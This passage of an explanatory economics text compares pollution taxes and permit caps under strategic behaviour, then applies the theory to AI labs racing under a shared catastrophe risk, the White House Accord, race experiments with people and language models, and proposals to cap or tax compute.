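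The scheme also charges every farm the full amount for the same tonne. Two colluding farms therefore pay 24 dollars between them for an extra tonne, so they can gain by polluting less than the target and collecting payments. In experiments, John Spraggon found in 2002 that ambient transfers led players to the efficient outcome, but François Cochard and colleagues found in 2005 that they performed very badly. Athanassoglou thinks that collusion played a large part in the failure. A Florida law applied this kind of policy by tying a tax on Everglades cropland to the total phosphorus in farm runoff.

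Ambient charges are also easier to manipulate when they adjust over time. Under the tax rule that Vossler and colleagues tested, if each of the two firms paid tax on all 6 million tonnes instead of on its own 3 million, an extra tonne would cost it 12 dollars in future tax, twice as much. The tax could then settle at zero, and both firms would stay at the target only because exceeding it would raise the tax.

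### What the regulator has to know

These schemes differ most in how much the regulator must know before it starts.

| Scheme | What the regulator observes | What it must know in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Tax revised from past behaviour | Total emissions | Slopes of abatement cost and damage, and whether firms are manipulating emissions |
| Cap revised from past behaviour | Permit price | The same slopes, and which firm can set the price |
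| Tax that adjusts towards a target | Total emissions | The right target |
| Tax tied to the stock | The stock and each firm's output | Demand, production costs, damage, decay, and how firms react to one another |
| Ambient transfer | The stock | Each polluter's gain from one more tonne at the target, and the decay rate |

The efficient rule of Benchekroun and Long therefore deals with strategic firms by assuming that the regulator already knows what it was watching them to learn. For a monopolist, the regulator can at least do without the slope of the demand curve, which does not appear in the formula. The adjusting tax requires far less information, but the regulator cannot use it to learn whether its target is a good one.

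The regulator could also ask the firms what abatement costs them. In *Prices versus Quantities with Strategic Communication between Government and Polluting Industry*, Miyaoka (2019) finds that an industry's reports are uninformative if the government is about to set a tax, but can be informative if it is about to set a quota. A quota can bring the industry windfall profits, so the industry's interests are not always opposed to the government's.

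In laboratory experiments reported in *Tell the Truth or Not?* (Requate, Camacho-Cuena and colleagues, 2019), firms exaggerated their emissions when permits were free and understated them when they had to pay. Their reports were close to the truth under an auction designed by Juan-Pablo Montero, which returns part of the revenue to bidders so that honest bids are the most profitable.

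## A permit market with few traders

In the last section's permit market, one firm set the price and the other accepted it. When several large polluters buy permits, each can influence the price but none sets it. Karp (2025), in *The role of information and market concentration in regulation*, compares a tax with a cap in this situation. The polluters, which Karp calls agents, could be firms in one industry or countries in an agreement.

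Each of n agents gains from its own emissions and suffers an equal share of the damage from total emissions. Each agent's abatement cost includes a shock common to all agents and a shock specific to that agent, who observes only the sum of the two. The common shock may also shift the marginal damage curve, by φ dollars for each dollar it adds to costs, where φ is again the intercept ratio. Increasing n divides the same factories among more owners, so the size of the economy doesn't change.

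Suppose four agents own equal parts of the factories from the first section. Each then has a marginal abatement cost of 24 − 8e dollars and bears a quarter of the damage. The ideal total is still 6 million tonnes, or 1.5 million per agent, at which the marginal abatement cost is 12 dollars.

### Why traders understate their demand

Under the cap, each agent tells the regulator how many permits it would buy at each price. The regulator picks the price at which the bids add up to the cap. Since the total is fixed, an agent can ignore the damage, but it knows that its bid affects the price.

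Write the agent's marginal abatement cost as m − se, and suppose that each of the other agents buys k fewer permits when the price rises by a dollar. For the agent to get one more permit, the others have to give one up, so the price must rise by 1/[(n − 1)k]. The agent pays this increase on all e of its permits. It therefore buys until

m − se = p + e/[(n − 1)k].

Solving for e shows that the agent's own demand falls by 1/(s + 1/[(n − 1)k]) for each dollar on the price. The agents are alike, so this must equal k, which gives

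**k = (1/s) × (n − 2)/(n − 1).**

An agent that took the price as given would have k = 1/s. The factor (n − 2)/(n − 1) is one half with three traders, two thirds with four and about 0.89 with ten. With two traders it is zero, and this kind of equilibrium does not exist.

The same factor weakens an agent's response to its own costs. Suppose that abatement costs one agent 4 dollars a tonne more than expected and another 4 dollars less. The first should emit 2 million tonnes and the second 1 million. With four traders, they emit 1.83 and 1.17 million. Total emissions still equal the cap, but the first agent cuts too much and the second too little. Their marginal abatement costs are 13.33 and 10.67 dollars instead of 12.

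This mistake costs about $0.22 million. Honest bidding would have saved $2 million compared with giving every agent an equal, untradable quota, so the traders lose one ninth of the gains from trade. In general, by Karp's formulas, the loss is 1/(n − 1)² of those gains. The loss is much smaller than the weak response suggests because the first permits traded save the most.

The treasury loses far more. With four traders, the expected permit price is 6 dollars instead of 12, so the auction raises 36 million dollars instead of 72 million. The lost revenue is a transfer to the polluters and does not count as a loss to society in the model.

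Two other studies suggest that a small permit market can work tolerably well. *Market power, private information, and the optimal scale of pollution permit markets* (Yates, Doyle and colleagues, 2013) applied a model of this kind to the Neuse River in North Carolina and found that the market's performance was not very sensitive to its structure. In the laboratory experiment reported in *Bilateral Oligopoly in Pollution Permit Markets* (Schnier, Doyle and colleagues, 2014), traders recognised the strategic incentive but exploited it less than theory predicts.

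Karp proves that welfare under a cap rises with the number of agents, and attributes this to agents bidding more honestly. But in the model, more agents also bring more independent cost shocks, which create more opportunities to trade. Going from three agents to very many doubles the expected gains from trade, and two thirds of that increase would occur even if everyone bid honestly regardless of the number of agents.

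### Restraint under a tax

Under a tax, no agent can affect the price, but each agent's emissions add to the total and so to the damage that agent suffers. In the example, marginal damage at 6 million tonnes is 12 dollars, and each agent bears 3 dollars of it, so a tax of 9 dollars is enough. If the regulator ignored the restraint this causes and set the tax at 12 dollars, emissions would fall to 4.67 million tonnes, well below the ideal 6 million.

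With more agents, each bears a smaller share of the damage and holds back less. The table shows both effects for the factory example, with φ equal to zero.

| Number of agents | Expected permit price under the cap | Gains from trade lost to understated bids | Tax with the same expected emissions | Extra emissions under the tax if everyone's costs rise by $2 (ideal: 0.67 million tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
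| 3 | $0 | 25% | $8.00 | 0.86 million |
| 4 | $6.00 | 11% | $9.00 | 0.89 million |
| 10 | $10.50 | 1.2% | $10.80 | 0.95 million |
| Very many | $12.00 | 0 | $12.00 | 1.00 million |

With three agents the permit price is zero in a normal year, so the cap would not bind in a year when abatement costs are unusually low. Karp's formulas assume that the cap always binds and that every agent always emits something, which rules out very loose and very strict policies.

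The last column matters for choosing between the instruments because a tax makes emissions respond too strongly to costs, and agents that bear part of the damage respond less. For each dollar of a common shock, emissions change by (1 − φ/n)/(f + b/n), where f and b are the slopes of the industry's marginal abatement cost and of total marginal damage. This is the ideal response from the section on carbon dioxide, except that φ and b are divided by n. A higher φ therefore makes emissions less volatile. Karp states the opposite in the text, apparently because the proof has a plus sign where the emissions equation has a minus.

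The restraint depends on the polluters suffering from their own pollution. Large countries suffer from their own carbon emissions, but the owners of a power station may bear almost none of the damage it causes. Karp notes that the model can allow for harm to outsiders. The larger the outsiders' share of the damage, the closer the polluters come to ignoring it.

### How concentration changes the ranking

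Karp splits welfare under either instrument into two parts. The first depends only on expected total emissions. The second reflects variation in total emissions from year to year and in marginal abatement costs across agents. If the regulator sets a tax and a cap with the same expected emissions, any difference in welfare between them comes from the second part.

With unlimited competition, the tax is better if b/f < 1 − 2φ, the criterion that Karp and Traeger found for carbon dioxide. For a large but finite number of agents, Karp's approximation amounts to an expected advantage for the tax of

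**σ²/(2f) × {1 − 2φ − b/f + [2(φ + b/f)² + τ(1 − b/f)]/n}.**

Here σ² is the variance of the common shock, and τ is the ratio of the variance of an agent's own shock to σ². When τ is high, an agent can infer little about others' costs from its own, which Karp describes as an imprecise private signal.

The first term in the square brackets is the benefit of the agents' restraint under a tax. The second arises because the agents' own shocks do not cancel out in a small group, so the industry's average cost varies, and Weitzman's slope rule applies to that variation too. The formula omits understated bids because the loss they cause shrinks with the square of n, and they add noticeably to the case for a tax only when there are three or four traders.

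If the damage curve is flatter than the cost curve, both terms are positive, so concentration favours a tax. For example, with a slope ratio of 0.2, an intercept ratio of 0.6 and a τ of 1, a cap is clearly better under unlimited competition. But in Karp's exact formulas, the tax is better with up to five agents, and the cap is better with six or more.

That switching point depends on how agents estimate the common cost shock. Karp has each agent use its own shock as the estimate. But if τ is 1, half of the typical variation in an agent's costs is specific to that agent, and an agent that knew this would halve its estimate. It would then see less reason to hold back when its costs were high, and the switch would come between four and five agents.

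The paper has no simulations, but it gives several thresholds:

- A less precise private signal favours the tax if b/f is below 1, and the cap if it is above 1.
- A higher φ favours the cap unless φ exceeds (n − 1)/2. With ten agents that would be 4.5, and the cap is far ahead long before then.
- More competition can favour the tax when φ is zero, but only if τ is above 8 and the slope ratio is in a middle range. If τ is 9, the range is from 1.5 to 3.

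Public and private information can also have opposite effects on the choice between a cap and a tax. Suppose the damage curve is flat but φ is large enough to make the cap better. The cap's advantage grows when the common shock becomes harder to predict, because emissions under a tax become more volatile. But larger shocks to individual agents reduce that advantage, because a tax lets each agent respond to its own costs.

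### A tax that depends on total emissions

With few agents, the regulator can also announce what Karp calls a smart tax, a schedule that ties the tax rate to total emissions. For the four agents in the example, the rate is 4.50 dollars plus 60 cents for every million tonnes they emit together.

At 6 million tonnes, the rate is 8.10 dollars. An agent that emits another tonne pays that rate, pays another 90 cents because the rate rises on its own 1.5 million tonnes, and suffers 3 dollars of damage. The total is 12 dollars, so each agent chooses the ideal amount. If abatement then costs everyone 2 dollars more than expected, the agents emit the new ideal total of 6⅔ million tonnes.

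In general, the slope of the schedule is

[(n − 1)/(n + 1)] × (b + φf)/(1 − φ).

The second factor is the slope that the smart cap needs when there are many firms. The first factor makes the schedule flatter for a small group of firms, because they already take into account some of the damage and their own effect on the rate. Karp uses the second factor to restate Weitzman's rule for the competitive case: a fixed tax beats a fixed cap when the marginal abatement cost curve is steeper than the smart tax.

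A smart tax is impractical with thousands of firms because neither they nor the regulator can observe total emissions as they occur, so a firm would have to decide how much to emit without knowing the tax rate. Karp and Traeger's smart cap avoids this problem by putting the information into the certificate price. Karp argues that a smart tax requires nothing new of agents when there are only a few of them, because each already has to predict what the others will do under an ordinary tax or cap.

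Karp proves that the smart tax leads selfish agents to act like a team whose members all maximise total welfare but do not share what they know. Their total emissions equal the amount that a planner who knew the average cost shock would choose. But such a planner could also announce the average, and the agents would then divide the total better than they could under any linear schedule.

Emissions can be divided poorly between agents. In the earlier example of two agents with opposite shocks of 4 dollars, each treats its own shock as a sign that everyone's costs have changed the same way, so the high-cost agent expects the others to emit more and holds back. The two emit 1.83 and 1.17 million tonnes, the same amounts as in the permit market. In the four-agent example, an ordinary tax does better than Karp's smart tax once τ exceeds 4/3. Agents that discounted their own shocks properly would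 avoid this problem, but the regulator would then have to know τ to set the right slope.

### Firms with power over their product

Karp's agents cannot influence the price of what they sell. *Weitzman revisited* (Heuson, 2008) studies identical firms that can. They are Cournot competitors, so each chooses its output while taking the others' output as given. A firm can reduce emissions by producing less or by filtering, and the regulator is unsure what filtering costs. Heuson compares a tax with a fixed, non-tradable emission limit for each firm.

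Cutting output also raises the price of the product, so consumers bear part of the cost of this kind of abatement. Under both instruments, the firms therefore cut output too much and filter too little. Any given reduction in emissions costs society more than necessary, and the marginal cost rises more steeply than it would with competitive firms.

Under Heuson's rule, which has the same form as Weitzman's, the emission limit is better if marginal damage rises faster than this distorted marginal cost. Because the distorted cost curve is steeper, market power strengthens the case for the tax, and a regulator that uses the competitive curve may wrongly choose the limit. The range in which it would make that mistake is narrow, because in Heuson's formulas the distorted curve for n firms is steeper than the competitive one by at most 1/[4n(n + 1)], or 12.5 per cent for a monopolist and about 4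 per cent for two firms.

Tradable permits can reverse the result. Mansur (2013), in *Prices versus quantities: environmental regulation and imperfect competition*, simulated the electricity market of Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Maryland, where large wholesalers withhold output to raise the price of power. Withholding reduced local pollution by about 9 per cent and substantially lowered the price of the region's permits. The lower permit price made it cheaper for other generators to replace the withheld output, whereas a tax would not have fallen. Mansur estimates that the welfare loss from imperfect competition would have been about 7 per cent greater under a tax. Heuson's model cannot capture this effect because its fixed limits have no permit price.

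### From one period to a lasting harm

All three comparisons are about a flow harm, but Karp connects the theory to stock harms through φ. Lasting cost shocks make φ positive for a stock, so anyone who uses a one-period model to think about climate change should normally assume a positive φ too. Karp calls this the leading case rather than a special one.

Policy strictness also matters more when the harm accumulates. In the linear model of a flow harm, loosening both instruments does not change which is better. With a stock, a government that expects weak policy now and in later years faces a steeper marginal damage curve, which favours a cap. In *The gains from international carbon trade*, Karp (2025) finds that under current climate policy, the lack of permit trade between countries outweighs this effect and makes a tax better.

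That paper also estimates that if countries aim to cut emissions by 40 per cent, a mechanism that revealed private information about costs and reallocated the cuts would lower abatement costs by 7 per cent. The saving would pay for only 1 per cent more abatement.

The one-period model leaves out how agents react to each other over time. Its traders cannot bid up today's price to loosen next year's cap, as firms did in the last section. Its taxed agents also emit less than they might if the harm came from a growing stock. If they expected one another to cut back as the stock grew, as countries do in the linear equilibrium, each would bear less of the damage from an extra tonne, and the tax would lose part of the advantage it gets from concentration.

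## AI developers racing under a shared risk of catastrophe

The polluters in Karp's model limit their pollution under a tax because each suffers part of the damage it causes. AI developers have a similar reason for restraint if one catastrophe could put them all out of business. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower development of the most capable systems so that safety research could catch up, and the heads of several rival companies supported the idea. But a company that slows down may lose its market position to a faster competitor.

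### Two firms and a safety threshold

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when profit-seeking firms would slow down without government action. In their model, two firms each choose a development speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed) and can change it at any time. A firm's capability is the total of its past progress. A safety threshold rises at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do. The threshold represents the state of safety research and of the institutions that deal with AI.

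A disaster cannot happen while both firms are at or below the threshold. Once the leading firm is above it, a disaster can happen at any moment and would permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that the disaster happens, given that it has not happened yet, and it never falls as the leading firm moves further above the threshold.

That distance is the stock in this model. It grows at a rate of 1 − g when the leading firm develops at full speed and shrinks at a rate of g during a pause. A pause therefore doesn't end the danger at once, just as carbon dioxide stays in the air after emissions stop.

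Until the disaster, a firm with capability A whose rival has capability B earns profits at rate e^(αA − βB). Its profits grow with its own capability at rate α and shrink with its rival's at a smaller rate β. Firms discount the future at a rate r greater than α − β. Development costs nothing, and only the date of the disaster is random.

Fudenberg and Koh look for Markov-perfect equilibria, where the state consists of the two capabilities and the threshold. They focus on two strategies. Under the racing strategy, a firm develops at full speed whatever happens.

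Under the pacing strategy, a firm that is behind races until it catches up. A firm that is ahead goes as far above the threshold as it judges worthwhile, then waits for its rival or the threshold to catch up. Two firms that are level race until they reach the threshold, then advance with it at speed g. They pause if they are slightly above it but race if they are far above it, because waiting would take too long.

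### When firms can pace each other

If two firms are level and exactly on the threshold, and both pace forever, they face no risk and their profits grow at a rate of g(α − β). Each dollar of current annual profit is then worth 1/[r − g(α − β)] dollars in present value. If both race, their profits grow faster, at α − β, but the hazard rises as they move past the threshold. Fudenberg and Koh summarise this rising risk with the effective hazard, λ, which is the constant hazard rate that would give racing the same value. Each dollar of current annual profit is then worth 1/[r − (α − β) + λ] dollars if both race.

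The main theorem compares λ with two cutoffs:

| Effective hazard λ | Both firms always race | Both firms use the pacing strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Equilibrium | Not an equilibrium |
| Between the cutoffs | Equilibrium | Equilibrium |
| Above (1 − g)α | Not an equilibrium | Equilibrium |

The lower cutoff is each firm's net loss of profit growth when both slow down from 1 to g. Each firm loses (1 − g)α from its own slower progress but gains (1 − g)β from its rival's. If the hazard is smaller than this net loss, racing is worth more than pacing. A firm can always secure at least the value of racing by racing alone, so pacing breaks down.

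The upper cutoff applies to a firm with a small lead over a rival that always races. If this firm slows down, it gives up the full (1 − g)α and gets nothing in return from its rival, so it slows down only if the hazard is larger than (1 − g)α.

The gap between the cutoffs is (1 − g)β. The more one firm's progress hurts the other, the wider the range in which the firms could end up either racing or pacing.

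For example, if α is 2, β is 1, g is 0.5 and r is 3, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. These numbers are rates per unit of time and only their ratios matter, so with a discount rate of 15 per cent a year, the same example has cutoffs of 2.5 and 5 per cent a year.

In Fudenberg and Koh's example, the effective hazard is 0.9, so both outcomes are possible. Pacing from the threshold is worth 1/2.5, or 0.4, and racing is worth 1/2.9, or 0.345. Both firms would prefer to pace, but neither can bring that about alone.

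Suppose one firm is on the threshold with a capability of 0.20 and its rival has 0.10. If the leader slows to 0.5 while its rival races, the rival catches up after 0.2 units of time. The leader's profits stay level during this time, because its own progress and its rival's cancel out, and they are worth 0.150. Discounting reduces the value of everything after that to 0.549 of what it would be worth today. The leader's total then depends on what the rival does next:

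| What the leader does | What the rival does | Value to the leader |
|---|---|---|
| Slows down, then keeps pacing | Catches up, then paces too | 0.150 + 0.549 × 0.4 = 0.370 |
| Races from the start | Races throughout | 0.345 |
| Slows down, then races | Races throughout | 0.150 + 0.549 × 0.345 = 0.340 |

The leading developer benefits from slowing down if its rival will also slow down after catching up. If the rival always races, the leader gets only a short period of safety and loses its lead.

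Faster safety progress, a higher hazard and greater patience all favour pacing. Faster safety progress helps because firms that keep to the threshold give up less growth. But if the hazard is proportional to the distance above the threshold, the racing equilibrium can persist even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can advance. Better-funded safety research therefore cannot guarantee that firms stop racing.

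Whether the pacing strategy works also depends on where the firms start. In the example with an effective hazard of 0.9, two firms that are level with each other pause if they start at most about 0.65 above the threshold. If they start any higher, they race forever even under this strategy, so it cannot return them to safety.

Firms could also base their decisions on past conduct, which Markov strategies rule out. They might pace until one of them races, and then all race forever. If the hazard rate never exceeds (1 − g)α, this threat can sustain pacing exactly when pacing is worth at least as much as racing. This condition gives the same lower cutoff as before, so basing decisions on past conduct doesn't help firms pace when the hazard is low.

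A low hazard in this sense may still be alarming. Firms in the model care about a disaster only because it ends their profits. In the example, where the discount rate is 15 per cent, they would race even at an effective hazard of 2 per cent a year. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted the losses to everyone else.

### Models that rivals cannot see

AI companies use some models internally before releasing them. To study this, Fudenberg and Koh assume that a new model earns profits, creates danger and becomes visible to the rival only after a fixed lag. A firm can then race in secret during the lag. By the time its rival finds out and starts racing too, the firm has a lead the rival cannot close.

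Pacing is still impossible if the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff. If the effective hazard is at or above the upper cutoff, firms can sustain pacing however long the lag is. If it is between the two cutoffs and the hazard rate always stays below (1 − g)α, they can sustain pacing only up to a maximum lag.

The maximum lag at which firms can sustain pacing depends heavily on how valuable a lead is. In the example with a discount rate of 15 per cent a year, so that α is 10 per cent and β is 5 per cent, Fudenberg and Koh's formula gives a maximum of 12 years if the hazard is a constant 4.5 per cent a year above the threshold. Raising α to 100 per cent and β to 95 per cent leaves the lower cutoff at 2.5 per cent but makes a lead far more valuable, and the maximum falls to less than four months. The second case seems closer to the AI industry, where a small lead can attract many customers,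 though neither set of numbers comes from data.

Firms that want to pace therefore benefit from showing each other what they have built. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an outside evaluator could work inside each company and report on its internal progress. Their example is METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities.

### Three labs in a takeoff period

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) numerically models a race between three labs. The race lasts for a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its compute to use for making its models more capable. It uses another 5 per cent for safety research and the rest to serve customers.

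A catastrophe at any of the three labs destroys the value of all of them. The hazard rises with model capability and the speed of progress, and falls as safety knowledge builds up. A year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later level of capability by 64 per cent. Delay therefore makes each stage safer but also adds months of exposure to the hazard.

The labs compete for a commercial prize, and finishing earlier improves a lab's chance of winning it. A one-year lead over two level rivals raises that chance from one third to 55 per cent.

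Gan measures the benefit of delay by the *value of a month*, which is how much one more month of delay lowers the cumulative hazard (the hazard rate summed over the whole period). If all three labs delay together, one of them still wins the prize, so the only loss from a month's delay is the 0.25 per cent by which the prize is discounted. A common rule should therefore slow the labs until the value of a month has fallen to 0.25 per cent.

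A lab that delays alone loses the same 0.25 per cent, plus 2.5 per cent because its chance of winning the prize falls. Because it removes only a third of the hazard that all three labs would remove together, it accepts another month only if a month's delay by all three is worth at least 3 × 2.75, or about 8.3 per cent.

| | Share of compute for capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
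|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Same labs, but speed doesn't affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

The common rule requires such a tiny share because the labs' compute doubles every six months. Halving the share from 50 to 25 per cent would delay the end of the period by only about four months. After 69 months, a lab has about 2,900 times its initial compute, so 0.06 per cent of its compute is more than three times what a racing lab uses for capability research in its first month.

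Labs would also race faster if there were more of them, and the probability of catastrophe would rise from 53 per cent with two labs to 81 per cent with four. Each additional lab brings its own compute in this comparison, but Gan scales the hazard so that adding labs does not increase it at a given research share.

### The prize and the unpriced hazard

Labs race faster than the common rule allows because they compete for the prize and because each ignores the danger its own speed creates for the other two. Gan calls the second reason the hazard externality.

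Removing the contest, so that speed no longer affects who wins the prize, would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 12 per cent. That is 91 per cent of the reduction that the common rule achieves. The contest accounts for less of the reduction if Gan removes the hazard externality first. Labs that count the full hazard from their own research but still compete for the prize spend 3.1 per cent of their compute on that research, and the probability of catastrophe is 33 per cent. Removing the contest then accounts for the remaining 39 per cent of the reduction. The contest's average share over the two orders is 65 per cent.

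The order matters because each problem makes the other worse. A lab that ignores two thirds of the hazard gives every private gain from speed, including a better chance of winning the prize, three times as much weight relative to the hazard.

The split also depends on how dangerous the race is. If the probability that racing causes catastrophe is 25 per cent instead of 75, the contest accounts for 44 per cent of the gap on average, and the hazard externality for more than half.

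Open publication would solve both problems in Gan's model. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, no lab could get ahead, and each lab's research would move all three forward. The labs would then slow to the same pace as under the common rule. In practice, labs publish with a delay and keep some findings secret, and foreign rivals can read whatever they publish.

### One lab's restraint

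If one lab alone adopts the 0.06 per cent share, its rivals cut their own shares from 50 to 35 per cent. The probability of catastrophe falls to 57 per cent, a reduction about a quarter as large as under a common rule. Gan concludes that labs would not keep a voluntary pledge to go slowly, because each would gain by breaking it.

That conclusion depends on when the labs make their choices. In Gan's model, each lab chooses one research share for the whole period instead of following a Markov strategy, so it cannot speed up when a rival pulls ahead or slow down when a rival does. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can react, which is why they can sometimes pace each other without outside enforcement. Labs that watch each other closely may therefore be able to keep a pledge that would fail in Gan's model.

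Most of Gan's inputs are assumptions. The number of labs, the 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes forecasts of AI progress. Gan sets how much safety research helps by using a target from the same example, a 40 per cent probability of catastrophe under strict safety rules. Gan also assumes the discount rate, the growth of compute and the size of the prize, which is set at half of the industry's total value.

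Gan also does not estimate how much a head start is worth. Gan assumes that racing labs spend half their compute on capability research, then sets the value of a head start at the level that would make them choose that share. Discounting and the hazard externality explain only 0.75 percentage points of the 8.3 per cent, and the model attributes the rest to the contest. The contest's large role is therefore partly a result of this method.

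The most important assumption may be that safety knowledge grows with time. If it didn't, delay would only add months of exposure, and in Gan's calibration even a common rule would not slow the labs down. The calibration also fails if a full-speed takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, because then no value of a head start leads labs to choose the 50 per cent share.

Neither model compares a tax with a cap. Fudenberg and Koh's model has no regulator. Gan's common rule resembles a cap, but it limits a share of compute instead of an amount, and Gan does not compare it with a tax. Both models also leave out uncertainty about the cost of slowing down, which is the usual reason to prefer one instrument to the other.

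### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of the text. Each company promises four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended,
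- an internal team that checks these controls,
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and
- an independent committee of its board that oversees the results.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". As NDTV Profit reported in *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), the accord contains no penalties and does not specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply.

The accord also does not limit speed. Gan therefore expects it to have no effect on the race, because each lab gains as much from going faster as before.

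Audits could reduce the danger if they lead labs to put more effort into safety. Suppose every lab raises the share of its compute spent on safety from 5 to 25 per cent. Racing labs then spend the remaining 75 per cent on capability research, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 53.6 per cent. If a common rule also sets the share for capability research, the probability falls to 4.1 per cent.

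The first of these results is probably too pessimistic. Labs in the model earn nothing from serving customers during the takeoff period, so they lose nothing by taking all the compute away from customers. A real lab would lose revenue by doing this, so it might not speed up as much.

Outside auditors could also make pacing easier in the way Fudenberg and Koh suggest, but only if rivals learn what the auditors find. Gan points out the accord does not require companies to publish the results.

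### Experiments with people and language models

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people play two companies in a technology race. The analysis covers 338 participants, recruited online. In each round, both players choose Safe, which moves them forward by 1 step, or Unsafe, which moves them forward by 1.5. Unsafe also earns more in the round. Players earn 1 point each if both choose Safe and 2 each if both choose Unsafe, but if their choices differ, the Unsafe player earns 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasts at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth on has a 20 per cent chance of being the last.

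The player who is ahead at the end wins 100 points, worth 2 pounds, and tied players share the prize. But a winner may then suffer a setback and lose everything. The probability of a setback is the share of rounds in which the winner chose Unsafe, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

The risk in this game therefore falls only on the winner or tied winners, and a reckless player's setback does not harm the rival. The experiment tests how rivalry affects risk-taking, but it does not include a shared catastrophe like the one in the two models.

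From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 64.0 per cent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, 55.8 per cent when it was 60 per cent, and 56.4 per cent when it was 90 per cent. The last figure is striking because, at that maximum risk, two players who always choose Unsafe can expect only 7 points each, while two who always choose Safe can expect 59. Two who always choose Unsafe can expect 61 points each when the maximum risk is 10 per cent and 27 when it is 60 per cent.

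Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would play more safely at 90 per cent than at 60, and that their general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. The group with the 10 per cent maximum did choose Unsafe more often, but the researchers added that group later, and a much larger share of its participants were South African than in the 60 per cent group.

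The rival's previous move mattered more. In one regression, the odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had chosen Unsafe in the previous round. The regression also controlled for who was ahead, so players seem to have responded to their rival's conduct and not only to the state of the race. Their behaviour looks more like the threat to race if the rival races than like a Markov strategy.

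The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both players chose Safe, the player who was ahead was less likely to choose Unsafe next, but this result was statistically significant in only one of the two most detailed regressions. These findings also came from unplanned, exploratory analysis.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) ran the same race with seven language models as players. Over the first five rounds, the models' average rate of Unsafe choices ranged from 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano to 83 per cent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, compared with 56 per cent for people. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe 33 per cent of the time. Each model played in a fairly consistent way, while people varied much more. In races with three to five players, adding competitors had no consistent effect.

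It is unclear whether these choices reflect an understanding of the game. Pham and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model outside the group of seven, on the rules. It recalled them correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22 per cent of the time.

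## Proposals to cap or tax computing power

The White House Accord leaves AI companies free to use as much compute as they can buy. Several proposals, most of them from 2026, would limit that compute or charge for it. Most of the proposed limits come from people who fear a catastrophe, and most of the proposed charges from people who worry about jobs, public revenue or electricity bills.

### Reporting thresholds and fixed limits

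Some laws use training compute to decide which AI models to regulate, but don't limit it. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model and manage its risks, but it may train a model of any size. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) puts the most advanced training runs at close to 10²⁷ operations, about a hundred times the threshold.

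A bill in the US House of Representatives uses a threshold in the same way. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026), AI data centres above 50 megawatts would have to report their environmental impact every year. The bill would not limit their electricity use.

A cap on computing power forbids any use above a set limit. Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025) proposes fixed caps on the compute that a developer may use to train an AI system and to run it. The essay also proposes a threshold for liability, set at most a tenth as high as the caps. Ordinary liability law would apply below the threshold. Above it, the developer of a highly general, capable and autonomous system could be liable for any harm the system caused, even without negligence.

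Aguirre's caps apply to each system separately, so a company could obey them and still train ten large models instead of one. Permit schemes can limit the total computing power used.

### Plan A's permits for compute and robots

The AI Futures Project, whose worked example supplied many of Gan's numbers, published *AI 2040* in July 2026. In it, Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and four colleagues recommend a plan they call Plan A. In their scenario, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, from 2030 to 2040.

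*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) quotes the plan's permit scheme. Countries would confine AI-run industry to closely monitored special economic zones and cap their production of robots and compute. Governments would auction tradable permits to build them and pay the revenue to citizens as a dividend.

According to *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review on the online forum LessWrong, the plan would let robots and compute grow fourfold a year. In 2032 it caps the United States at 80 million robots and as much compute as 5 billion H100s, a data-centre chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022. A permit for one robot costs about 200,000 dollars. At that price, permits for all 80 million robots would be worth 16 trillion dollars, roughly enough to pay every American the plan's 2032 dividend of 45,000 dollars. Rodriguez and Cox, who summarise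 a podcast interview with Kokotajlo, describe a tighter limit of one doubling a year.

The scenario's cap allows fourfold growth a year, which matches today's pace. Growiec and colleagues report that the compute behind frontier models already doubles every six months. The cap binds in the scenario because AI-run factories could otherwise expand even faster.

The permits are only part of what delays superintelligence, because the plan also slows progress in AI abilities directly, with a near-total pause around 2035. According to the review, the robot cap would soften economic shocks and make it harder for a country to rebuild its chip factories quickly if the deal collapsed.

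The review quotes the researcher Tom Davidson, who objects that allowing compute to grow is dangerous because, if the deal broke down, the chips built in the meantime would make the race faster and more dangerous than if nobody had tried Plan A. The reviewer replies that researchers would by then know more about how to align AI with human interests, which could matter more than speed. If Davidson is right, the chips themselves are the dangerous stock, and the cap only slows its growth.

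### Permits for risky training and for everyday use

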